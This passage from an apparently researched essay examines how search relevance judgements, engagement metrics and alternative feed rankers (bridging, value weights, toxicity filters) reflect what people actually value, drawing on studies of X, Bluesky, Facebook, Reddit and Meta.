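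Voorhees's result also covers only comparisons. In legal cases, people may want to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found, and that share depends on who decides what is relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) lists overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between professional reviewers. A single expert judging the same documents at different times reached 0.602 to 0.806. The gap between those ranges suggests that individual inconsistency doesn't explain most of the disagreement between reviewers. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian dataset for searching legal rules, 18% of query–document pairs received the lowest grade (0) from one person and the highest (2) from another. The paper attributes some of this to legitimate differences in how people read the query.

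A stable ranking of systems can still favour one that fails many searchers. Suppose 60% of people who type "chemist" want a pharmacy and 40% want a scientist, and there are two excellent pages for each meaning. One system shows both pharmacy pages first. Its normalised score for the top two positions is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, an average of 0.60. Another system shows a pharmacy and then a scientist. It scores 0.61 for the first group and 0.39 for the second, an average of 0.52. Because the ranking is reliable, the first system would probably win again with a new panel of assessors drawn from the same population, even though it shows two in five people nothing they want in the top two positions.

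### What searchers say they want

People also look for more than relevance to a topic. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops at which 21 people audited a search engine built on Wikipedia. Before using it, participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They mentioned relevance most often, but tied it to trustworthiness, accuracy, evidence and whether a source suited the setting, such as scientific articles for a medical question. They also wanted results without political or commercial bias, and some control over the ranking.

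Participants then searched for "famous doctor". A system that matched keywords had a normalised score of 0.09, and one that used a language model to interpret the query had a perfect 1. They much preferred the second, but noticed that most of the doctors in its results were dead, male or European. The score could not reflect this, because each page was about a famous doctor and the formula adds up pages one at a time. A single researcher also graded the pages, so a score of 1 means that the order matched that person's grades.

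The workshops also showed a gap between what people want and what they notice. For a search on "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, the researchers added the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to an unrelated biography, which raised it from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the results at first and became suspicious only after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely. People who say they want trustworthy results may therefore be satisfied with results that only look competent, and their ratings of a page would not always reflect the difference.

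The workshops had 21 participants from around one university, all of whom had applied to take part. Before asking what mattered to them, the organisers led an audit of TikTok and showed them a search for "chemist" that returned few women or people from ethnic minorities, so it isn't surprising that bias came up. The workshops are better evidence that people mean several things by "relevant" than of how many people care about each meaning.

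Designers would still have to choose among these aims. Coghlan and colleagues compare possible search engines to a customer servant, a librarian, a journalist and a teacher. A customer servant returns results that match the literal query, while a librarian tries to work out what the person really wants, perhaps from what they have read before. If someone who enjoys stories about faked moon landings searches for "moon landing", a librarian might offer another such story. Many people would call that story relevant but untrustworthy, and a single grade can't record both judgments.

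### When to keep the votes

A majority vote is good enough for some questions. Bazaid and Zubiaga used one themselves to decide whether each comment was in the right dialect, and dropped 739 comments that fewer than two of the three labellers confirmed. Speakers may occasionally disagree about a dialect, but those cases mattered little. One set of relevance judgements is also enough to choose the better of two search systems overall, if there are many queries and the assessors don't share a bias.

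Moderators need to know how many readers called a comment toxic, even though they must either hide it or leave it up. A children's site might hide a comment if three readers in ten call it toxic, while a political forum might hide it only if nine in ten do. With only the majority label, both sites have to use a cut-off of half. A platform that lets people set their own filters also needs to know who objected. At present, those filters are likely to work worst for the people whose views differ most from everyone else's.

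Platforms might also send divisive comments to a human moderator and handle the rest automatically. The Arabic results suggest that a model can't yet identify those comments reliably from their wording, so a platform would have to pay several people to read each doubtful one. Fifteen labels per comment would be expensive, but the platform could reserve them for comments near the cut-off. For ambiguous searches, engineers could report a separate score for each meaning, so that people don't mistake an average of 0.60, made up of a 1 and a 0, for a better result than it is.

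Keeping each labeller's vote adds almost nothing to the cost of a dataset, and anyone who wants a majority label can still calculate one. Bazaid and Zubiaga list five earlier Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny, of which only one kept individual labels. Another had three labellers per comment but excludes every comment on which they disagreed, so nobody can use it to find out how a model handles the difficult ones.

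## Whether engagement shows what people value

Labellers and search assessors at least answer a question about each item. Social media companies rarely ask their users anything. They record engagement instead and treat it as evidence of what people want to see. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and preferences people report when asked "stated preferences".

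### The case for watching what people do

Users produce engagement data every time they visit a feed, without doing anything extra. A feed selects from thousands of posts for each person, and few people would rate even twenty of them a day. Behavior may also reflect people's preferences more accurately than their survey answers do. Someone who says in a survey that they want long reports on foreign policy may be describing who they would like to be.

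People use feeds ranked by engagement more. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on people who had been using X's chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts. A random half of them were moved to the algorithmic feed. Seven weeks later, 82% of that half were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

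According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), executives care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement for more of it. This is a reasonable defence of using engagement, since someone who returns for years presumably gets something from the service. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement, and that most of their experiments last less than three months. Sending fewer annoying notifications, for example, may reduce use at first and improve retention only months later, so a team that ended its test after a few weeks would drop the change.

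### Impulsive and considered preferences

Engagement could mislead even a company that wanted only to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this with a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

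In the model, a user looks at one post after another. After each post there is a probability *q* that the user, on reflection, still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the post prompts an impulse to see the next one, whether or not the user still wants to be there. The paper calls *p* the content's moreishness. A wanted post is worth *v* on average, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time a post takes. On average,

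posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted and the second covers those viewed afterwards on impulse. The impulsive posts add to engagement but subtract from the benefit. Suppose a wanted post is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1 per post:

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
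| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As engaging as possible by this route | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of ten posts, so a company that measured only visit length could not tell which one left its users better off. If the company made the content any more moreish than 0.83, users would expect a loss from each visit and stop coming. Engagement would climb steadily and then drop to nothing, which may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

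Moreish content isn't always bad in the model. If the most moreish posts are also somewhat better, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9, while engagement keeps rising.

The model also limits how far retention can be used to defend engagement metrics. It assumes that people decide whether to visit after reflection, so a user who returns must expect to be no worse off for visiting. But that user may be gaining almost nothing, and if people also open the app on impulse, their return is even weaker evidence that they value it.

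Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered preferences as the user's real ones. That is open to doubt, because someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos may call it wasted only because they think they should have been reading. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested both kinds of preference. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict the answers. In an experiment with 6,488 other people, they recommended to each person the article that the models predicted they would most "actually" want, the one they would most "ideally" want, or one picked at random. These are the results for the 2,504 people in the first two groups whose "actual" and "ideal" recommendations would have differed, with ratings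 on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Article they "actually" wanted | Article they "ideally" wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the "actual" model's articles more but felt worse off afterwards, so the two kinds of preference do seem to differ. The experiment can't show which kind a feed should serve. It also measured both by asking people, and it didn't cover late-night scrolling, when impulses may be stronger.

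### What people see and what they want

Critics of engagement ranking often treat three claims as one, namely that it changes what people see, that it shows them things they don't want, and that it changes what they believe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed could show a football fan more football without annoying them, or annoy people every day without changing their politics.

There is good evidence that X's algorithm changes what people see. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would each have seen in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often.

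Engagement can misrepresent what readers value partly because some readers like and share more than others. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, model a news site where a click adds one point to an article's popularity and a like or share can add another hundred. Suppose ten moderates click on one article and one of them shares it, while five people with extreme views click on another and three of them share it. The first article leads 10 to 5 on clicks alone, but the second leads 305 to 110 once shares are counted. Earlier research found that people with extreme views like and share more, so such a ranking reflects their tastes more than other readers' tastes, even if everyone shares only what they value.

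Establishing whether people want what they see is harder, because it requires asking them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, and they also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, their own emotions and, for political tweets, any hostility towards a political side. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

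The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of the newest tweets typically varied:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
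| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings of anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the newest ones. Yet people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, and less only when the tweets were about politics. By that measure, an algorithm trained on a vast record of behaviour barely beat simply showing the newest tweets. But the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

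Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each as 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger than the algorithm's selection, and were less partisan and less hostile. But they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, which suggests that people's ratings partly reflected a preference for politics they agreed with.

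Many tweets had the same score. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the selection became considerably less hostile without tilting further towards the reader's own side. They had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce in so small a pool, but a platform could search for them.

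### Values at odds with the feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with people's broader values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed a survey on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. A language model trained on human ratings identified the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The researchers then estimated which values made such a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

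A rank correlation measured how closely each person's ranking of the 19 values matched the order in which the feed favoured them. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.302. The algorithm's selection from those posts had a slight negative correlation with people's values, at −0.150. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation was still negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

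The researchers suspect replies are responsible. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with their values (−0.070). At the time, X gave predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. A user who argues with an infuriating post may therefore be shown more like it and argue with those too.

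This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 of 961 actions, and the study did not test the mechanism experimentally. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the result when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, since users were less likely to like or repost it. X's later boost to predicted replies between friends may also have weakened the cycle. Nikita Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but he didn't say how X measured that.

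People may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares about protecting nature, for example, may want to see a post that mocks conservation so they can answer it. Participants in the Twitter audit said directly whether they wanted each kind of tweet, so the audit is better evidence of what people want to see, though its data are older.

### What people believe

Evidence that feeds change beliefs is weaker. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. A companion experiment that showed people fewer reshared posts also left their opinions unchanged.

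Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the experiment. Among the 3,759 of these who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to political attitudes, a result similar to that of Meta's experiments.

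Switching the algorithm on did affect the other 1,206, who had started on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Unfavourable views of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Those who switched were also more likely to rank issues such as immigration and crime as priorities.

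The difference probably arose because people shown the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it had promoted. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still follow them and see their posts. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not measure traits such as a desire for control.

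Neither switch changed which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side, and neither had a significant effect on well-being. The well-being result is some evidence against the idea that X's algorithm was showing users posts that were hard to resist but bad for them. Seven weeks may be too short to change a party loyalty held for decades, though it was long enough to shift opinions about events in the news.

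All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's posts as they were. If engagement ranking leads political parties to post more attacks, as some told Facebook it had, people with chronological feeds will see those attacks too, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, looked for this wider effect in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared how attitudes changed among people more and less exposed to Facebook after it adopted its points for meaningful interactions in 2018. Ideological extremism and hostility between political sides grew more among the more exposed. This method can pick up changes in what people post, which the experiments can't. But exposure to Facebook wasn't random, so heavy users may have been growing more extreme for other reasons.

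### What companies gain from asking

Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to survey questions about single posts and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. The workshop's report, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), calls such surveys one of the two most promising near-term options, along with better measures of quality. It found little public evidence about using surveys to steer a feed towards long-term outcomes such as well-being.

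Pinterest has given a similar reason for looking beyond engagement. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warning that ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from". The company surveys people about qualities such as inspiration and relevance, and uses the answers to judge new ranking models before launching them. The dating app Hinge asks users whether they met a match in person and how the date went, which reflects what they came for more closely than swipe counts do.

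The most detailed public account comes from Meta. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions about recommended videos: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 responses across 18 countries. Answers to the question about returning were better than answers to the other two, and better than engagement, at predicting whether people came back the next day. They helped most with people who seldom clicked on anything.

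Since almost nobody answers a survey about any given video, Meta trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day test, this improved engagement, retention and measures of content quality. The researchers also corrected for differences in response rates between groups of users. If 10% of heavy users respond but only 2% of occasional users do, each occasional user's answer must count five times as much. This method can correct only for differences the company has recorded, which would exclude, for example, a tendency of irritated people to close the survey.

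These results suggest that asking users can help a company's business, but they don't show that it serves users' considered preferences. Meta favoured the question about returning because the answers predicted whether viewers returned, which the company already wanted. A viewer who can't stop watching may truthfully answer "very likely". The question about whether the video was worth their time seems closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by benefit, but it was a weaker predictor of returning.

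### Problems with stated preferences

The Knight-Georgetown Institute says few companies use surveys directly in ranking because surveys take effort to design, interrupt people and produce inconsistent answers. Even a perfect survey could leave it unclear whether people were describing what they want to read or what they think a feed should carry. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. Some of their choices reflected concerns about what other people should see. A person may think that a feed should carry careful reporting on a famine, and say so, without wanting to read it after work.

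Preferences about single posts also don't show what people want from a whole feed. The young adults considered the balance of perspectives across the feed and traded trustworthiness against relevance. Suppose someone would like two out of every ten posts to be about football. They may honestly say "yes" to each football post a survey shows them, and a system that ranks by those answers could then show them only football posts.

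Ranking by broad values has a similar problem. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become "value echo chambers", which he called a scary prospect. He also guessed that many people want to see diverse content and engage with those who disagree with them, though he had no data on this and the 19 values may not capture it. Answers in the Twitter audit suggest the opposite, at least for single tweets. But someone can reject every tweet from the other party and still want a balanced feed. A company that promised to follow stated preferences would have to choose between the two.

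## Whether feeds ranked by other objectives do better

A company that stops ranking by engagement still needs another score to rank posts by. Researchers have tried scoring posts by whether political opponents both like them, by the values they express, by their tone and by the reliability of their source. In most of these systems, a classifier produces the score from the post's text. These scores are also metrics, and they can leave out as much as a count of likes does, though they leave out different things.

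### Community Notes

Bridging means ranking items higher when people from opposed groups approve of them. X uses it for Community Notes, short comments that users write to correct or explain other people's posts. Other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X displays only notes with a high enough score. If the score were the average rating, whichever side had more raters could get its favourite notes displayed.

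*Community Notes by X* explains that the system counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as the sum of four terms:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generously user u tends to rate. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ, which can be positive or negative, and fₙ is the note's position on the same scale. When the user and the note are on the same side of zero, the product fᵤfₙ is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note's score is iₙ, which is what remains of its ratings after the model has accounted for generous raters and for people liking notes from their own side.

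Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters | 90 | 50 |
| Right-wing raters | 10 | 50 |
| Average rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
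| Note's score, iₙ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A simple average ranks A first. The model explains most of A's ratings by viewpoint, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 gives the left's rating of 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 gives the right's rating of 0. A's score is therefore only 0.1, while B's is 0.4. If another thousand left-wing users rated A as helpful, its simple average would rise to nearly 1, but its score in this example would stay the same.

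The system calculates the positions that best reproduce everyone's ratings, without asking users about their politics, so "viewpoint" means whatever division best explains who disagrees with whom. This makes more use of disagreement than a majority vote does, because it matters who approved of a note as well as how many. But the formula contains no term for whether a note is true. Note A could be a well-sourced correction of a false claim popular on the right, or a partisan jibe with the same ratings, and X would be unlikely to display it in either case. Bridging is therefore likely to work worst on the most divisive subjects, where a correction may be most useful.

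Bridging also depends on who volunteers to rate. To join Community Notes, a user needs an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record with X, and has to rate other people's notes before writing any. Even these volunteers rate only a small fraction of the notes. A feed has far more posts than Community Notes has notes, and people on the other side will never see most of those posts, let alone rate them. Designers who want to rank a whole feed by bridging therefore usually use a model to predict how each side would respond.

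### Feeds weighted by values

Another approach is to let each person say what the feed should favour. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system around 19 values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, the same values that Epstein and colleagues had compared with X's feed. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

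For example, someone might give caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.5 and wealth −1, and leave the other 16 values at zero:

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parish holds its yearly charity supper | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Neighbours cook for a sick family | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A millionaire shows off a gift to a hospital | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The supper comes first even though this person cares most about caring and the neighbours' post expresses more of it.

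Unlike engagement ranking, the system lets two people who would click on the same posts ask for different feeds. But a score of 0 for tradition can mean either that a post has nothing to do with tradition or that it attacks tradition, so a weight of −1 pushes down posts that support tradition without raising posts that criticise it. News that an old friend has moved house may express none of the 19 values, in which case it scores 0 however much the reader would like to see it. When people reordered their feeds this way, all 19 values became more prominent on average, because the ranking favours posts with an obvious message.

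Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell that the system had done what they asked. In the first test, 141 people each saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Recognition varied by value, from 90% for caring to no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others).

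In the second test, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Some people who could use all 19 sliders complained that there were too many, and some who were limited to two or five complained that they had to leave out values that mattered to them. People who can barely recognise the feed they asked for will probably also struggle to notice when the weights are wrong.

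These tests measured recognition, so they don't show whether people preferred the new feeds or were better off with them. The system also reordered only posts that X's algorithm had already selected from a much larger pool. A user who turned up "protecting nature" got the posts that most strongly expressed that value out of about 200 that X had chosen largely for engagement.

GPT-4o's scores differed by an average of 0.95 points from the mean score of several human raters. An individual rater's scores differed by 1.07 points from the mean of the others, so the model was at least as good as a person at predicting how a group of strangers would read a post. But it can't predict how a particular user will read a post from someone they know.

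### Experiments on X and Bluesky

Other researchers have tested whether changing a feed affects how people feel about their political opponents. The Meta experiments of 2020 found no effect when they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change. For ten days, their browser extension moved posts that it classified as likely to polarise lower in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that this reduced polarisation by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party. Ten days is too short to know whether the effect would last.

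William Brady and colleagues built whole feeds on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders create them. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", lowered the ranking of posts from people who post very often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely.

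The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, but they didn't post, like or share any differently.

People with the diversified feed saw less toxicity and outrage than those with the engagement feed, and they judged more accurately what others found inappropriate. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This is good evidence that a calmer feed need not be duller, at least for Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users. It is weaker evidence for the new ranking itself, because showing the newest posts first also reduced contentious content, and because the diversified feed changed several things at once. Brady credits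 the result to limiting a small number of extreme users. A designer could do part of that by counting how often people post, without using a classifier to analyze the posts.

A calmer feed can also mislead people about what others post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies in which 7,295 people used a simulated social network. Engagement ranking made moralised and emotional political posts more prominent, which led people to overestimate how normal it was to write them. A bridging algorithm reduced the number of these posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were. People treat a feed partly as a sample of what others think, and ranking by any quality related to opinion makes that sample less representative.

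### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest of these field experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed data from 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension on their computers. Whenever a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. About 2,700 participants kept the platforms' own ranking, and the rest each got one of five alternatives.

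Two of the rankers scored posts and comments by tone. "Uprank Bridging" moved up those that classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted points for insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.

Diverse Approval came closest to the idea behind Community Notes, but it used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead of human raters. The model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post. The post's score was the lower of the two predictions. The ranker then replaced political posts in people's feeds with ones that scored at least 3.

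Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that went against expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News kept the existing posts and added stories from 95 news outlets rated highly for reliability, matched to topics the person already saw.

The table shows changes compared with the platforms' own ranking. "Polarisation" combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people would be with friends from each. "Experiences" combines four questions, including whether people had learned something useful and whether they had seen anything bad for the world. Both are in standard deviations, and a dagger marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

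| Ranker | Polarisation | Experiences | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† | −0.37† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† | −0.46† | −0.14 |
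| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 | −0.38† | −0.04 |

Together, the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If polarisation follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, about 40 points out of 100, fell by about 1.5 points, though this result alone is not significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger, but it is fair, and a platform could keep a new ranking running indefinitely. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

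People's reported experiences got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues don't know why this bothered people, but suggest that news can be depressing and that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted.

The effects on time are more encouraging for anyone hoping that companies will adopt such rankings. On these computers, people spent only about three minutes a day on X, so an extra half a minute is an increase of about 16%. If X tuned its ranking to maximise time, outsiders should not have been able to raise it this easily. But the paper's headline figures for all five rankers together need some caution. They are almost identical to its figures for the two tone rankers alone, and they include 0.32 extra minutes on X,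 while the five separate effects on X average only 0.13 minutes.

Diverse Approval's result is the hardest to interpret. It is the only one of the five rankers designed around approval from both sides, yet it had no clear effect on polarisation and reduced time on X by about a sixth. Perhaps people find posts that both parties would approve of a little boring. But the researchers did not systematically check GPT-4o-mini's predictions against what Republicans and Democrats think, so the experiment may have tested the model's stereotypes of each party more than it tested bridging.

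The experiment's limits mostly make its effects look smaller than they might be. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit then, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. But politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write whatever the classifier counts as constructive, so they might begin an attack on an opponent with a touching personal story.

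### Hiding toxic posts

The most worrying result comes from an experiment that removed abusive posts from people's feeds, a change few would object to. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether this made people feel better. They expected that it might, since people with a gentler feed could come to see the world as less hostile.

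Their browser extension scored posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit with Perspective, a widely used classifier from Jigsaw. Perspective predicts what share of human raters would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. This score keeps more of the raters' disagreement than a majority label would. The researchers hid everything that scored above 0.33, which at least a third of raters were predicted to call toxic.

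The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. For 30% of them, the extension hid toxic posts, and for another 30% it also hid posts that a second classifier flagged for treating opponents as inferior. A further 20% had a similar share of posts hidden at random, so that the researchers could separate the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing posts in general. The last 20% had nothing hidden. Participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression at the start and again after six weeks. The researchers ran the experiment twice, during the 2024 election campaign and in mid-2025.

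The filter removed nearly all toxic material, which made up 7.75% of what people saw in the two comparison groups and 0.05% in the two filtered groups. But symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered groups relative to the comparison groups. Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression scores by about 1 point out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points; 31% of the sample had started above that level.

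People who had posts hidden at random did slightly better than those with nothing hidden, though the difference could easily be chance. The filtered groups did worse than the random group by 0.20 standard deviations, and the results were similar for both versions of the filter and in both years. In a smaller follow-up at twelve weeks, the filtered groups were still 0.13 standard deviations worse, though that estimate is less certain.

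Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that when the filter hid rude posts, it also took away users' sense of company. Perspective scores a post's words as a stranger would read them. If a woman's brother swears about his landlord or a friend picks a fight over a football manager, a stranger sees bad language, but she learns how her brother is doing and what her friends are talking about. Hiding these posts makes her feed more polite, but also makes it seem that fewer people she knows are around.

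Several results fit this explanation. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, more than anything else the researchers measured, while anger and fear of missing out barely changed. The harm was also greater for people who saw more posts from peers (personal accounts rather than public figures and organisations), increasing by 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of these posts in their feeds. The harm was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics and fewer know one another.

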